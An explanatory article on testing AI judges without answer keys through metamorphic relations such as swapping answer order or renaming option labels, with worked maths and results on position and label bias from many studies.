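# Metamorphic Invariance Testing of AI Judges

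## AI judges, missing answer keys and metamorphic tests

An AI judge is a language model, together with its prompt and settings, that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Metamorphic invariance testing checks such a judge without an answer key. The tester alters something in the judge's input that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers or the phrasing of an instruction, then runs the judge again and counts how often the verdict changes. The technique comes from software engineering, where researchers proposed it in 1998 for programs whose output was hard to verify.

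Developers now rely on AI judges at most stages of building a model. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), whose system *SANE* writes tests for judges, note that developers use judges to score benchmarks, select training examples, supply reward signals for later training, and decide whether a new model or prompt is fit to deploy. A quirk in a judge therefore affects every ranking and every model that depends on its verdicts.

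In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and gives it a score or a yes/no verdict. Both kinds of prompt name a criterion, the property the judge should assess, such as factual accuracy or professionalism. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt of each kind. The judge must answer the pointwise prompt with a whole number from 0 to 100 and the pairwise prompt with A, B or a tie.

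Each format has drawbacks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of AI judges, points out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared (ten systems make 45 pairs per question, a hundred make 4,950). Pointwise judging, which scores each answer on its own, avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is the main format for collecting preference data, while pointwise judging suits work that needs an absolute grade, such as marking a student's solution against a rubric.

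### Why gold labels are scarce

The obvious way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts that people accept as correct, usually because human annotators gave them. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. They also describe human evaluation as "exceptionally slow and costly". In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts from the relevant occupation spent over an hour on each comparison on average, and agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. An automated grader agreed with the experts on 66%. With labels this noisy, one disagreement between a judge and an expert is weak evidence that the judge erred.

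Many researchers use automated judges without checking them against human verdicts. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, 61 of which used an automated judge, most often a language model, to decide correctness. Only 14 of the 61 checked that judge against human verdicts. Medicine does only somewhat better. Of 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 used no human expert to validate the judge, and the median study used three.

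Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives another reason answer keys are missing, which has little to do with cost. Teams that trained their own classifiers had to build a labelled dataset first and could hold some of it back for testing, but a team that adapts a ready-made language model with a prompt and a few examples never builds one. When outputs are open-ended, annotators may also disagree about what a correct answer looks like, so spending more money does not necessarily produce an answer key.

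### Checking relations instead of answers

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models and named it the oracle problem. A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program's output is right. The oracle problem arises when no such procedure exists or using one is impractical. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed running the program more than once and checking whether its outputs relate to each other as they should.

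One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it isn't practical to check the result by listing every route. But if all the links run both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester therefore runs the program again with the end points swapped. If the two distances differ, the tester knows the program is faulty without knowing the true distance.

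Search engines are a more familiar example. In *Metamorphic Relation Patterns for Query-Based Systems*, Segura, Durán and colleagues consider a search for hotels in London on a booking site. An outsider cannot say which hotels should appear, but sorting by price and sorting by review score should return the same set. If a hotel appears under only one order, the site has a fault.

The first search here is the source input, and the search that the tester derives from it is the follow-up input. The rule that connects their results is a metamorphic relation: it states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication,

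$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)), \qquad n \ge 2,$$

where $f$ is the system under test, $R_i$ relates the inputs and $R_o$ relates the outputs. For the hotels, $R_i$ is "same search, different sort order" and $R_o$ is "same set of results". A test reports a violation when $R_i$ holds and $R_o$ does not.

Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of two decades of this work, require a metamorphic relation to follow necessarily from what the system is supposed to compute and to involve more than one distinct input. Running the identical prompt twice is therefore not a metamorphic test in their sense. Anyone testing a judge still has to repeat prompts, because a language model can return different verdicts on the same prompt, and some of the changes after a rewording would have happened without it.

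The method is attractive mostly because it saves effort. Terragni notes that a tester writes a relation once and can then apply it to any number of unlabelled inputs.

### Invariance, equivariance and direction

The 1998 report already contains two kinds of relation, in an example about solving simultaneous equations. Exchanging two of the equations leaves the solution unchanged, which is an invariance. Exchanging two columns of coefficients swaps two of the unknowns, so the corresponding entries of the solution must also swap, which is an equivariance. If $t$ is the change to the input, invariance requires $f(t(x)) = f(x)$, while equivariance requires $f(t(x)) = s(f(x))$, where $s$ is a known, matching change to the output. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a faulty solver returns the correct solution to a system of three equations, so substituting the solution back into the equations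 reveals no error. The solver then fails on the same system with two equations exchanged.

Most relations for a pointwise judge are invariances; for example, a score of 7 should still be 7 after a harmless rewording of the instructions. But in pairwise judging, the letters A and B refer to positions in the prompt, so a judge that picked A must pick B after the answers are swapped in order to choose the same answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026) correctly states that a stable judge reverses A and B and keeps its ties, but calls the test an "invariance check". This loose name is common, and harmless as long as the tester translates the letters back before comparing them. Without that step, a judge that always replied A would get a perfect score when it should fail on every pair.

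The same translation works for probabilities. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) converts a probability $p$ of choosing the answer displayed as A after the order is swapped into $1-p$ for the candidate originally shown as A. If a judge gives displayed A 0.8 in the first order and 0.3 after the swap, it has given the same answer 0.8 and then 0.7, a modest shift that doesn't change the verdict. For longer lists, *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) defines permutation equivariance as each candidate keeping the same score wherever it appears in the list.

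A directional test changes the input so that the output should move in a known direction. Segura and colleagues describe a video search that returned 1,245 results, and 710 once they restricted it to high definition. Nobody needs to know the right number to know that a filter must never increase it. Ludwick and Hsiao apply the idea to a judge of toxicity. They take a neutral passage about a neighbourhood programme, append a belittling remark that contains no profanity, and require

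$$s_{\text{aug}} \ge s_{\text{base}} - \varepsilon,$$

where the two scores are those of the longer and the original passage and $\varepsilon$ allows for random variation. The direction depends on the criterion: additional relevant detail should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage.

Invariance and directional tests came to language models largely through CheckList, a testing method based partly on metamorphic testing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList and used it to test commercial sentiment classifiers on tweets about airlines. Replacing one place name with another should not change the sentiment, but it changed the prediction of Google's classifier in 20.8% of cases. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame." should never make the predicted sentiment more positive, but with the same classifier it did so, by more than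 a small tolerance, in 34.6% of cases.

CheckList also includes an early order swap, for the task of deciding whether two questions are duplicates. "Duplicate" means the same thing whichever question comes first, so, unlike in pairwise judging, the label should stay the same after the swap. Two models with about 91% accuracy on the benchmark changed their prediction in 4.4% and 2.2% of pairs. Despite their accuracy, the same models failed other, equally simple CheckList tests almost every time.

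### The 191-relation study

Cho and colleagues ran the broadest trial of metamorphic tests on language models. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined relations explicitly, and collected 191 distinct relations for 24 language tasks. Under most of these relations, the output should stay equivalent after a change such as a paraphrase, a typing error or an irrelevant extra sentence. They implemented 36 of the relations and ran them on four tasks: question answering, sentiment analysis, inference between two sentences, and identifying how two entities in a text are related. They kept the model's instructions fixed and changed only the text it worked on.

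Three models went through 561,267 tests, each made up of a source input and its follow-up. On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models at 14%, but this was a version from late 2023, and the figures should not be used to judge current models. The wide variation across relations will probably hold up better than the rates themselves.

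The researchers read more than 900 of the violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. They had drawn equal numbers from every combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% describes the typical combination and can't simply be multiplied by the 18%. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a separate description of the software, puts the share of false alarms between 0% and 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

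The most common cause of false alarms was an input change that altered too much or too little. One simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and a model that misunderstands the question after that has not obviously made a mistake. Other false alarms occurred because the software compared the meaning of two free-text replies and sometimes failed to match "unknown" with another way of saying the same thing. Such comparison errors should be much less of a problem for AI judges, because a verdict of A, B, a tie or a number needs no interpretation. The researchers found none in the sentence-inference task, where the model chooses among three fixed labels. Anyone testing a judge still has to check whether each input change preserves meaning.

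Repeating a failed test does not settle whether the failure is a genuine fault. Cho and colleagues re-ran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. About 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, so chance alone does not explain most violations. But among the violations they had checked by hand, 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad input change recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine faults. If a rewording has changed the question, a good model will give a different answer from the original in every run, so the test will keep failing.

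### What a violation proves

Suppose the relation is valid, so that the correct verdicts on the source and the follow-up must agree once any letters have been translated back. If the judge's two verdicts disagree, at least one is wrong, but the test does not show which. If they agree, both may be right or both may be wrong. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) states this asymmetry for software in general, adding that a violation means a fault only if the tester has defined the relation correctly. For a judge, this condition excludes cases such as a forced choice between two equally good answers, which has no correct verdict.

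The 191-relation study shows how often a relation holds even though the source output is wrong. Its datasets had gold labels for the source inputs, so the researchers could sort every test by whether the relation held and whether the source output was correct.

| | Source output correct | Source output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

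Roughly a third of the tests that passed had a wrong source output. This is partly because free text is hard to score, but the share was still about 28% in the sentence-inference task, which has three fixed labels. The 11% in the lower left are cases that the labels on the source inputs would have missed. Some had a wrong follow-up output, and others will be false alarms.

Testing more relations helps catch more faults, but may still miss some. In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on six conventional programs in which three to six diverse relations per program revealed at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect. They add that even a complete set of relations might still fall short of an oracle, because each relation is necessary for correctness but need not be sufficient. A judge can also be consistently wrong, so Zheng and colleagues warn that high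 consistency may not imply high accuracy. A judge that gave every answer 7 out of 10 would pass every invariance test, and also the toxicity test above, which only requires that the score not fall. A judge that always picked the longer of two answers would pass every order-swap test, but would be wrong whenever the shorter answer was better.

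## Swapping the order of two answers

The order swap is the standard metamorphic test for pairwise judging. The tester shows the judge a question and two answers, x followed by y, and records the verdict. The tester then repeats the prompt with y before x, changing nothing else. The order doesn't affect which answer is better, so the judge should pick the same answer both times.

### Mapping letters back to answers

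Since the letters refer to places in the prompt, A means x in the first call and y in the second. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, a statistical method for combining verdicts from people and AI judges, exchange A and B in every reply to the second order and leave ties alone. With three possible replies to each prompt, a pair can come out in these ways:

| Reply to (x, y) | Reply to (y, x) | What the judge did |
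|---|---|---|
| A | B | Picked x both times |
| B | A | Picked y both times |
| A | A | Picked the first position both times |
| B | B | Picked the second position both times |
| Tie | Tie | Declared a tie both times |
| Tie in one order, A or B in the other | | Declared a tie once |

Swap consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. The flip rate is the share on which it picks x in one order and y in the other, which happens when it replies A twice or B twice. A pair with a tie in only one order counts towards neither, so the two figures may not add up to 100%.

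These quantities often go by other names. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses three measures. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the first, position consistency, as how often a judge selects the same response after the swap, which is swap consistency. The second, preference fairness, measures how far the judge favours one position over the other. The third, repetition stability, measures how reliably the judge repeats its verdict on identical prompts. A judge can do well on fairness and badly on consistency. For example, if it always picks the first position on half of the pairs and always the second on the rest, it favours neither position overall but reverses its verdict after every swap.

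### The 2023 experiments

Zheng and colleagues ran an early version of the test on MT-Bench, their set of 80 open-ended questions. They called GPT-3.5 twice on each question to get two similar answers, then gave each pair to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent | Favoured first position | Favoured second position | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
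| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The prompt told the judges not to let the order influence them. This seems to have helped only a little. A shorter prompt without that instruction, and without the request to explain the verdict first, lowered consistency by between one and seven points. (Part of Claude-v1's poor result comes from the name "Assistant A", an identifier that moves with position.)

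Order can also decide which of two models wins a comparison. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed this with answers from ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna-13B to 80 questions. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 in a single reply. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won on 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, and Vicuna won on 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. The two orders produced conflicting results on 66 of the 80 questions with ChatGPT as the judge and on 37 with GPT-4.

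Win rates can also stay the same when individual verdicts reverse. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with a weaker model, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna won 92.5% of the time in both positions. The verdicts on four questions differed between the two orders, but the changes happened to cancel out.

The direction of a model's bias can change with the setup. ChatGPT leaned towards the second answer in this experiment, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, leaned strongly towards the first on MT-Bench, where the prompts and answers were different. Zheng and colleagues also found that adding three sample judgments to the prompt switched GPT-3.5's bias from the first position to the second.

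### Ties and unreadable replies

Two testers can run the same judge on the same pairs and publish different consistency figures, because they count ties differently. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, with these results:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 70 |
| First position both times | 16 |
| Second position both times | 6 |
| Tie once | 8 |

Suppose the tester's software could not read one of the two replies for ten further pairs. The tester can drop these pairs or count them as failures.

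| Tie rule | Consistency, unreadable pairs dropped | Consistency, unreadable pairs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| A tie in one order is a failure | 70/100 = 70% | 70/110 = 64% |
| Only a switch between x and y is a failure | 78/100 = 78% | 78/110 = 71% |
| Pairs with a tie in one order are left out | 70/92 = 76% | 70/102 = 69% |

The judge's behaviour is the same in all six cells, but its consistency ranges from 64% to 78%. Without the unreadable pairs, swap consistency as defined here is 70% and the flip rate is 22%. The other 8% of pairs have one tie.

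Unreadable replies can have a much larger effect than this. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B as a judge and asked it for two scores, it failed to follow the output format on 78.8% of pairs, so its consistency was only 11.2%. Among the 17 readable pairs, it was consistent on nine, or 53%. Vicuna often wrote a sentence declaring one answer better, which a person could have understood but the software could not parse. *LLMAdBench* accepts a reply only if it is valid JSON, a structured data format, with a choice for every question, and never infers a missing choice from the explanation.

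Tie rules also affect measures of accuracy, including the finding that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time. On first-turn MT-Bench answers, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes when Zheng and colleagues left out all ties and all pairs on which GPT-4 had reversed its verdict. When they kept those votes and counted reversals as ties, agreement was 66%. Chance agreement was also lower, at 33% instead of 50%, because there were three possible verdicts. Treating reversals as ties is a sensible way to produce a cautious verdict, but a reader who sees only the final verdicts cannot tell how many of the ties were reversals.

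### Noise and position bias

A judge can reverse its verdict after a swap because the order influenced it, or because its verdict would have changed on a second run anyway. Two simplified judges show how well the flip rate can distinguish these causes.

Suppose first that a judge pays no attention to position and never declares a tie, but is noisy. On each call it picks its preferred answer with probability $p$, independently of the other call. It reverses if it picks the preferred answer in one order only, and this can happen in two ways:

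$$\text{flip rate} = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the judge reverses on 18% of pairs. The worst case is $p = 0.5$, where the judge chooses at random and reverses on half of them.

Now take a judge that ignores the content and picks the first position with probability $a$. Since the answers trade places, it picks different answers whenever it picks the same position twice:

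$$\text{flip rate} = a^2 + (1-a)^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $a = 0.8$ this judge reverses on 68% of pairs, and with $a = 1$ on all of them.

A flip rate clearly above one half therefore cannot come from noise alone. This ceiling rises to two thirds if the tester counts a tie in only one order as a change, because a judge that chooses at random among A, B and tie changes its verdict that often. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured inconsistency on 1,120 pairs and found 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. This is above both ceilings, so position must have influenced the verdicts. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, at 25.3%, and Qwen3-4B, at 44.4%, are below both, so their rates alone cannot show the cause.

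Real judges respond to content, so position bias usually changes only some of their verdicts and the flip rate stays below half. Two judges can both reverse on 30% of pairs for different reasons. One has no position bias but picks its preferred answer 82% of the time. The other always gives the same verdict on a given prompt, but it picks the same answer in both orders on only 70% of pairs and takes whichever answer comes first on the rest. The tester has to resend identical prompts to tell them apart, because only the first judge will then change its verdicts, again on 30% of pairs.

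This is the reason for subtracting the repeat flip rate from the flip rate. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the judge picks x when x comes first, and $p_2$ the probability that it picks x when x comes second. If the runs are independent and there are no ties, the flip rate for this pair is $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. The repeat flip rate is $2p_1(1-p_1)$ in one order and $2p_2(1-p_2)$ in the other. Subtracting the average of these two leaves

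$$\text{excess flip rate} = (p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

The excess is zero exactly when the order doesn't affect the judge's probabilities. If a judge picks x 90% of the time when x comes first and 60% of the time when x comes second, the judge reverses its choice on 42% of swaps and 33% of repeats, an excess of 9 points.

The repeats need to cover both orders. Suppose a judge is undecided when x comes first ($p_1 = 0.5$) but always picks x when x comes second ($p_2 = 1$). It reverses on half of the swaps and on half of the repeats in the first order. A tester who repeated only that order would find no excess and wrongly conclude that position had no effect.

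Even without repeats, the direction of the reversals gives some evidence of whether they come from position bias or noise. Noise alone would make a judge choose the first position both times as often as the second position both times, with probability $p(1-p)$ each. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 chose the first position both times in 30% of cases and the second in 5%, a difference far too large for noise alone to explain. But an even split does not rule out position bias, since a judge may favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others.

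For the same reason, a judge's average lean towards one position is a poor substitute for its flip rate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. This lean ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If we ignore ties, a judge that picks the same answer in both orders gives one win to each position, so only reversals contribute to the lean. The lean is half the difference between the share of pairs where the judge picks the first position both times and the share where it picks the second both times. Qwen 3 8B must therefore have reversed on at least 38% of pairs. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that its reversals were almost evenly split between the two positions, but not how many there were.

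### Results from 2026

Zhang and colleagues swapped the order of the two news summaries in each pair they showed to three inexpensive judges. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, and this should remove most of the noise. The table gives the number of pairs on which the verdict changed.

| Judge | First position both times | Second position both times | Other changes |
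|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

The percentages that accompany these counts are shares of the changed verdicts, not of all pairs. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's 87% under "second position" is 794 of the 908 changed verdicts. The experiment drew on 1,000 pairs, though Zhang and colleagues do not state a total for this count. If it covers all 1,000, the flip rates are about 11%, 30% and 80%. The last is far higher than noise could produce. The prompt made the judges reply with a single letter, without reasoning first, so the same models might do better with room to compare the summaries.

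Zhang and colleagues also estimate each judge's bias with a model that separates it from the judge's view of the answers. Here $\theta$ is how strongly the judge prefers x to y, and $\beta$ is its pull towards the first position:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{picks } x)}{P(\text{picks } y)} = \begin{cases} 2\theta + 2\beta & \text{if } x \text{ comes first} \\ 2\theta - 2\beta & \text{if } x \text{ comes second.} \end{cases}$$

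Adding the two lines isolates $\theta$, and subtracting them isolates $\beta$. With only one order, a tester learns just the sum $\theta + \beta$, so a strong answer in second place looks the same as a weak answer helped by its position. The estimates of $\beta$ were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Under this model, the three judges would pick the first of two equally good summaries in about 45%, 24% and 1% of their non-tied verdicts, respectively.

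Larger models also often reverse their verdicts when the two answers are very similar. *LLMAdBench* asks judges to compare two copies of a chatbot's response that contain the same advertisement in different places, with its wording changed slightly to fit. Eight frontier models judged 1,548 such pairs with the adverts labelled as sponsored and again without labels. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts changed after the swap. Grok-4.1 had the lowest rate at 24.4%, slightly below GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest at 44.1%.

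These averages cover six criteria, and the results varied widely between them. With labelled adverts, GPT-5.4 changed 13% of its verdicts on which version read more naturally, but 52% on which advert it would be more likely to click. A single consistency figure for GPT-5.4 as a judge would not accurately describe its behaviour on either question.

Ties also affect these results, because *LLMAdBench* counts a tie in both orders as consistent and tells judges to declare a tie when they are unsure. For one criterion, judges compared how well the two versions preserved the usefulness of the main response. With unlabelled adverts, Gemini-3.1-Pro declared a tie on 91% of these pairs and changed only 12% of its verdicts, while GPT-5.4 declared a tie on 3% and changed 26%. A tie may well be the right verdict, since the main response is the same in both versions, but Gemini changed fewer verdicts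 largely because it declared so many ties.

GPT-5.4 also reversed some verdicts despite having almost no average preference for either position. On overall preference, it chose the first-displayed version in 49% of its non-tied verdicts, but swapping the order changed 13% of those verdicts with labelled adverts and 23% with unlabelled ones. Some of these changes may be noise, and some may be position effects that favour the first version in some pairs and the second in others.

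Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, instead had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, in a random order each time. The paper reports mean "flip rates" of 13.3% and 13.9%, meaning the share of runs that disagree with the majority verdict. Because the order varied, these rates mix noise with the effect of order, so they are neither swap rates nor repeat rates.

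The figure also understates how often two runs disagree. If a share $f$ of the runs goes against the majority and there are no ties, two runs chosen at random differ with probability $2f(1-f)$. For a question where $f$ is 14%, this probability is 24%, so Yagubyan's estimate that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a re-run is too low. The instability also varied between questions. The median question had a rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge, eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20%.

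Setting the temperature to zero reduced the mean rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the rest to small computational differences between runs, such as rounding. If these runs also shuffled the order of the answers, as the main runs did, position bias could be another cause. On a question where a judge always picked the answer in the same position, it would choose each answer about half the time even with no noise, and GPT-4.1-mini did reach 50% on one question.

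The paper's evidence of position bias is also weak. GPT-4o-mini favoured "Response A" on 72% of questions, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote Response A for every question, and as Yagubyan acknowledges, the judge may have favoured its own answers.

### Why close pairs flip most

Position can change a verdict only if it outweighs the judge's preference between the answers. In the model from *BayesJudge*, the favoured answer changes with the order exactly when $|\beta| > |\theta|$. Similarly, noise will often make a judge with only a slight preference pick the other answer. The next table applies the formulas above to a judge with GPT-4o-mini's estimated bias and to the same judge without that bias.

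| Preference $\theta$ | Picks its preferred answer, no position bias | Flip rate from noise alone | Flip rate with $\beta = -0.57$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 88% | 21% | 31% |
| 2 | 98% | 4% | 6% |

In experiments, order affected GPT-4's verdicts more when the two answers were closer in quality. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, two models of similar strength, and it gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of pairs. When it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, that figure rose to 98.8%. Wang and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference between the two answers' scores and found that order affected GPT-4 heavily when the scores were at most one point apart, and much less when they were three or more points apart.

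A weaker version of the pattern appears in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society* (2025), which had a judge compare pairs of scientific papers. The judge's verdicts were more consistent for pairs with a larger gap in review scores, but the relationship was slight. Review scores are a rough guide to quality, which may have made the relationship look weaker than it is.

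Consistency also varies with the subject of the question. On MT-Bench, it was 36% for humanities questions and 42% for writing, but 86% for both mathematics and coding. Zheng and colleagues suggest that judges are more confident on mathematics and coding, though they are often wrong.

Reversals mostly affect pairs where either verdict would be defensible, but they can still distort the overall result. Random noise tends to average out over many questions, whereas position bias shifts every close pair in the same direction if one model's answers always appear in the same place. This is how Vicuna's share of wins went from 2.5% to 82.5%.

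Because flips are concentrated on close pairs, consistency rates from different datasets are also not comparable. Suppose a judge is consistent on 60% of close pairs and 98% of easy ones. Its overall consistency is 68% on a dataset where four fifths of the pairs are close, and 90% on one where four fifths are easy. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 35% of MT-Bench pairs in 2023, and the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* changed theirs on 31.4% in 2026. These similar rates don't show that judges have barely improved, because the *LLMAdBench* answers differ only in where an advert appears, which makes them much harder to separate than most pairs a judge will see. To compare two judges, a tester needs to give them the same pairs, with the same prompt and the same rule for ties.

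## Renaming the options while their positions stay fixed

Swapping the order of two answers changes both their positions and their labels, because the usual judging prompt, such as the one in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, always puts the heading "Assistant A" above the first answer and "Assistant B" above the second. If the verdict changes after a swap, the cause may be position bias or label bias, a tendency to favour an option because of its identifier, whatever its position.

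Zheng and colleagues saw this problem in 2023 and repeated their MT-Bench swap test with the assistants renamed. With the new names, Claude-v1 picked the first position both times on 11% of pairs, down from 75%, and the second position both times on 29%, up from 0%. Its consistency rose from 24% to 56%. Much of its apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Renaming had little effect on GPT-3.5, whose consistency rose from 46% to 51%, and almost none on GPT-4, which went from 65% to 66%.

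### The four arrangements

With two answers, two positions and two labels, there are four ways to build the prompt. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, a method for correcting biased judges, number them from 0 to 3:

| Arrangement | Shown first | Shown second | Reply that picks x |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | A: answer x | B: answer y | A |
| X1 | B: answer y | A: answer x | A |
| X2 | A: answer y | B: answer x | B |
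| X3 | B: answer x | A: answer y | B |

Comparing X0 with X1 isolates position, because x moves from first to second place and takes its label A along. Comparing X0 with X3 isolates the label, because x stays first and only its letter changes. The ordinary order swap compares X0 with X2, where x changes both its place and its letter. (*CalibraEval* describes this last step as swapping the identifiers, which is misleading, since the answers trade places too.)

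A judge that always picks the first answer and a judge that always replies A both reverse their verdicts on every ordinary swap, so the standard test cannot tell them apart. The extra arrangements can, because the first judge always reverses when the answers move with their labels attached and never when only the labels change, while the second does the opposite.

### How two biases can cancel

Label bias and position bias can also pull in opposite directions, and then the ordinary swap may miss both. This is easiest to see in log-odds, the measure that *BayesJudge* uses, which is positive when x is the likelier choice. Suppose the effects simply add up:

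$$\log\frac{P(\text{picks } x)}{P(\text{picks } y)} = s \pm p \pm \ell$$

Here $s$ is the judge's preference for the content of x. The position effect $p$ counts as plus when x comes first and minus when it comes second, and the label effect $\ell$ counts as plus when x is called A and minus when it is called B. Take a judge that slightly prefers x ($s = 0.3$), leans towards the first position ($p = 0.5$) and leans equally strongly away from the letter A ($\ell = -0.5$):

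| Arrangement | Calculation | Log-odds | Probability of picking x |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0: x first, called A | 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.3 | 57% |
| X1: x second, called A | 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.5 | −0.7 | 33% |
| X2: x second, called B | 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.3 | 57% |
| X3: x first, called B | 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.3 | 79% |

The ordinary swap gives log-odds of 0.3 for x both times, so the judge looks consistent. But if x moves to second place and keeps its letter, the log-odds fall to −0.7 and y becomes the more likely choice. Both biases are larger than the judge's actual preference between the answers.

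Counting flips from X0 alone would still miss the label bias. Going from X0 to X3 raises the probability of x from 57% to 79%, which leaves the favoured answer unchanged, whereas the same exchange of letters between X1 and X2 reverses it. A tester who has the log-odds $L_0$ to $L_3$ from all four arrangements can recover each quantity directly:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{4}(L_0+L_1+L_2+L_3), \quad p = \tfrac{1}{4}(L_0-L_1-L_2+L_3), \quad \ell = \tfrac{1}{4}(L_0+L_1-L_2-L_3).$$

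The four numbers also allow a check on the assumption that the effects add up. If they do, $L_0 + L_2$ equals $L_1 + L_3$, as in the example, where both sums are 0.6. X1 and X3 list B before A, an odd order that may lead a judge to weigh the answers differently. If it does, the two sums will differ.

The biases can also reinforce each other. With $s = 0.3$ and both effects at 0.25, the ordinary swap changes the log-odds from 0.8 to −0.2 and reverses the verdict. Changing only the position or only the label would not reverse it.

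Any estimate based on the two ordinary orders has the same limit, including the bias $\beta$ in *BayesJudge*. *BayesJudge* estimates a strong bias towards the second summary for Claude Haiku 4.5, but this could be a bias towards the second position, the letter B, or both. The distinction may not matter for correcting verdicts from that one prompt format, but it does matter for changing the labels or reusing the estimate with a prompt that has none.

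### Removing the labels

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Chujie Zheng et al., 2023) studied the same problem in multiple-choice questions, testing 20 models on three benchmarks. Moving every right answer to option A raised the accuracy of the open model Llama-30B on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, from 53% to 68%, while moving them all to option D lowered it to 41%.

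The team considered two explanations, position bias and token bias. It used "token bias" to mean label bias, a tendency to give more probability to certain identifier tokens (a token is a unit of text that a model reads or writes, here a single letter).

To separate the two, the team first shuffled the letters, so that the options might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Any letter could now stand in any place, and a remaining preference for a letter could not come from its position. Next, it removed the letters and had the model choose among the option texts themselves. Both experiments used the same measure of bias. For each letter (or place, once the letters were gone), the team computed how often the model found the right answer when it stood there, and then took the standard deviation of these percentages. A model with no bias would score close to zero. The results for GPT-3.5 on MMLU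 and on ARC, a set of science questions, were:

| Prompt | MMLU: spread | MMLU: accuracy | ARC: spread | ARC: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Shuffling hardly changed the spread, but removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Chujie Zheng and colleagues concluded that token bias was a main cause and that position bias was weaker and less regular. Using other symbols did not eliminate the spread, which was 6.8 on MMLU with lower-case letters and 3.8 with the numbers 1 to 4. Telling GPT-3.5 to consider the options fairly left the spread at 6.1.

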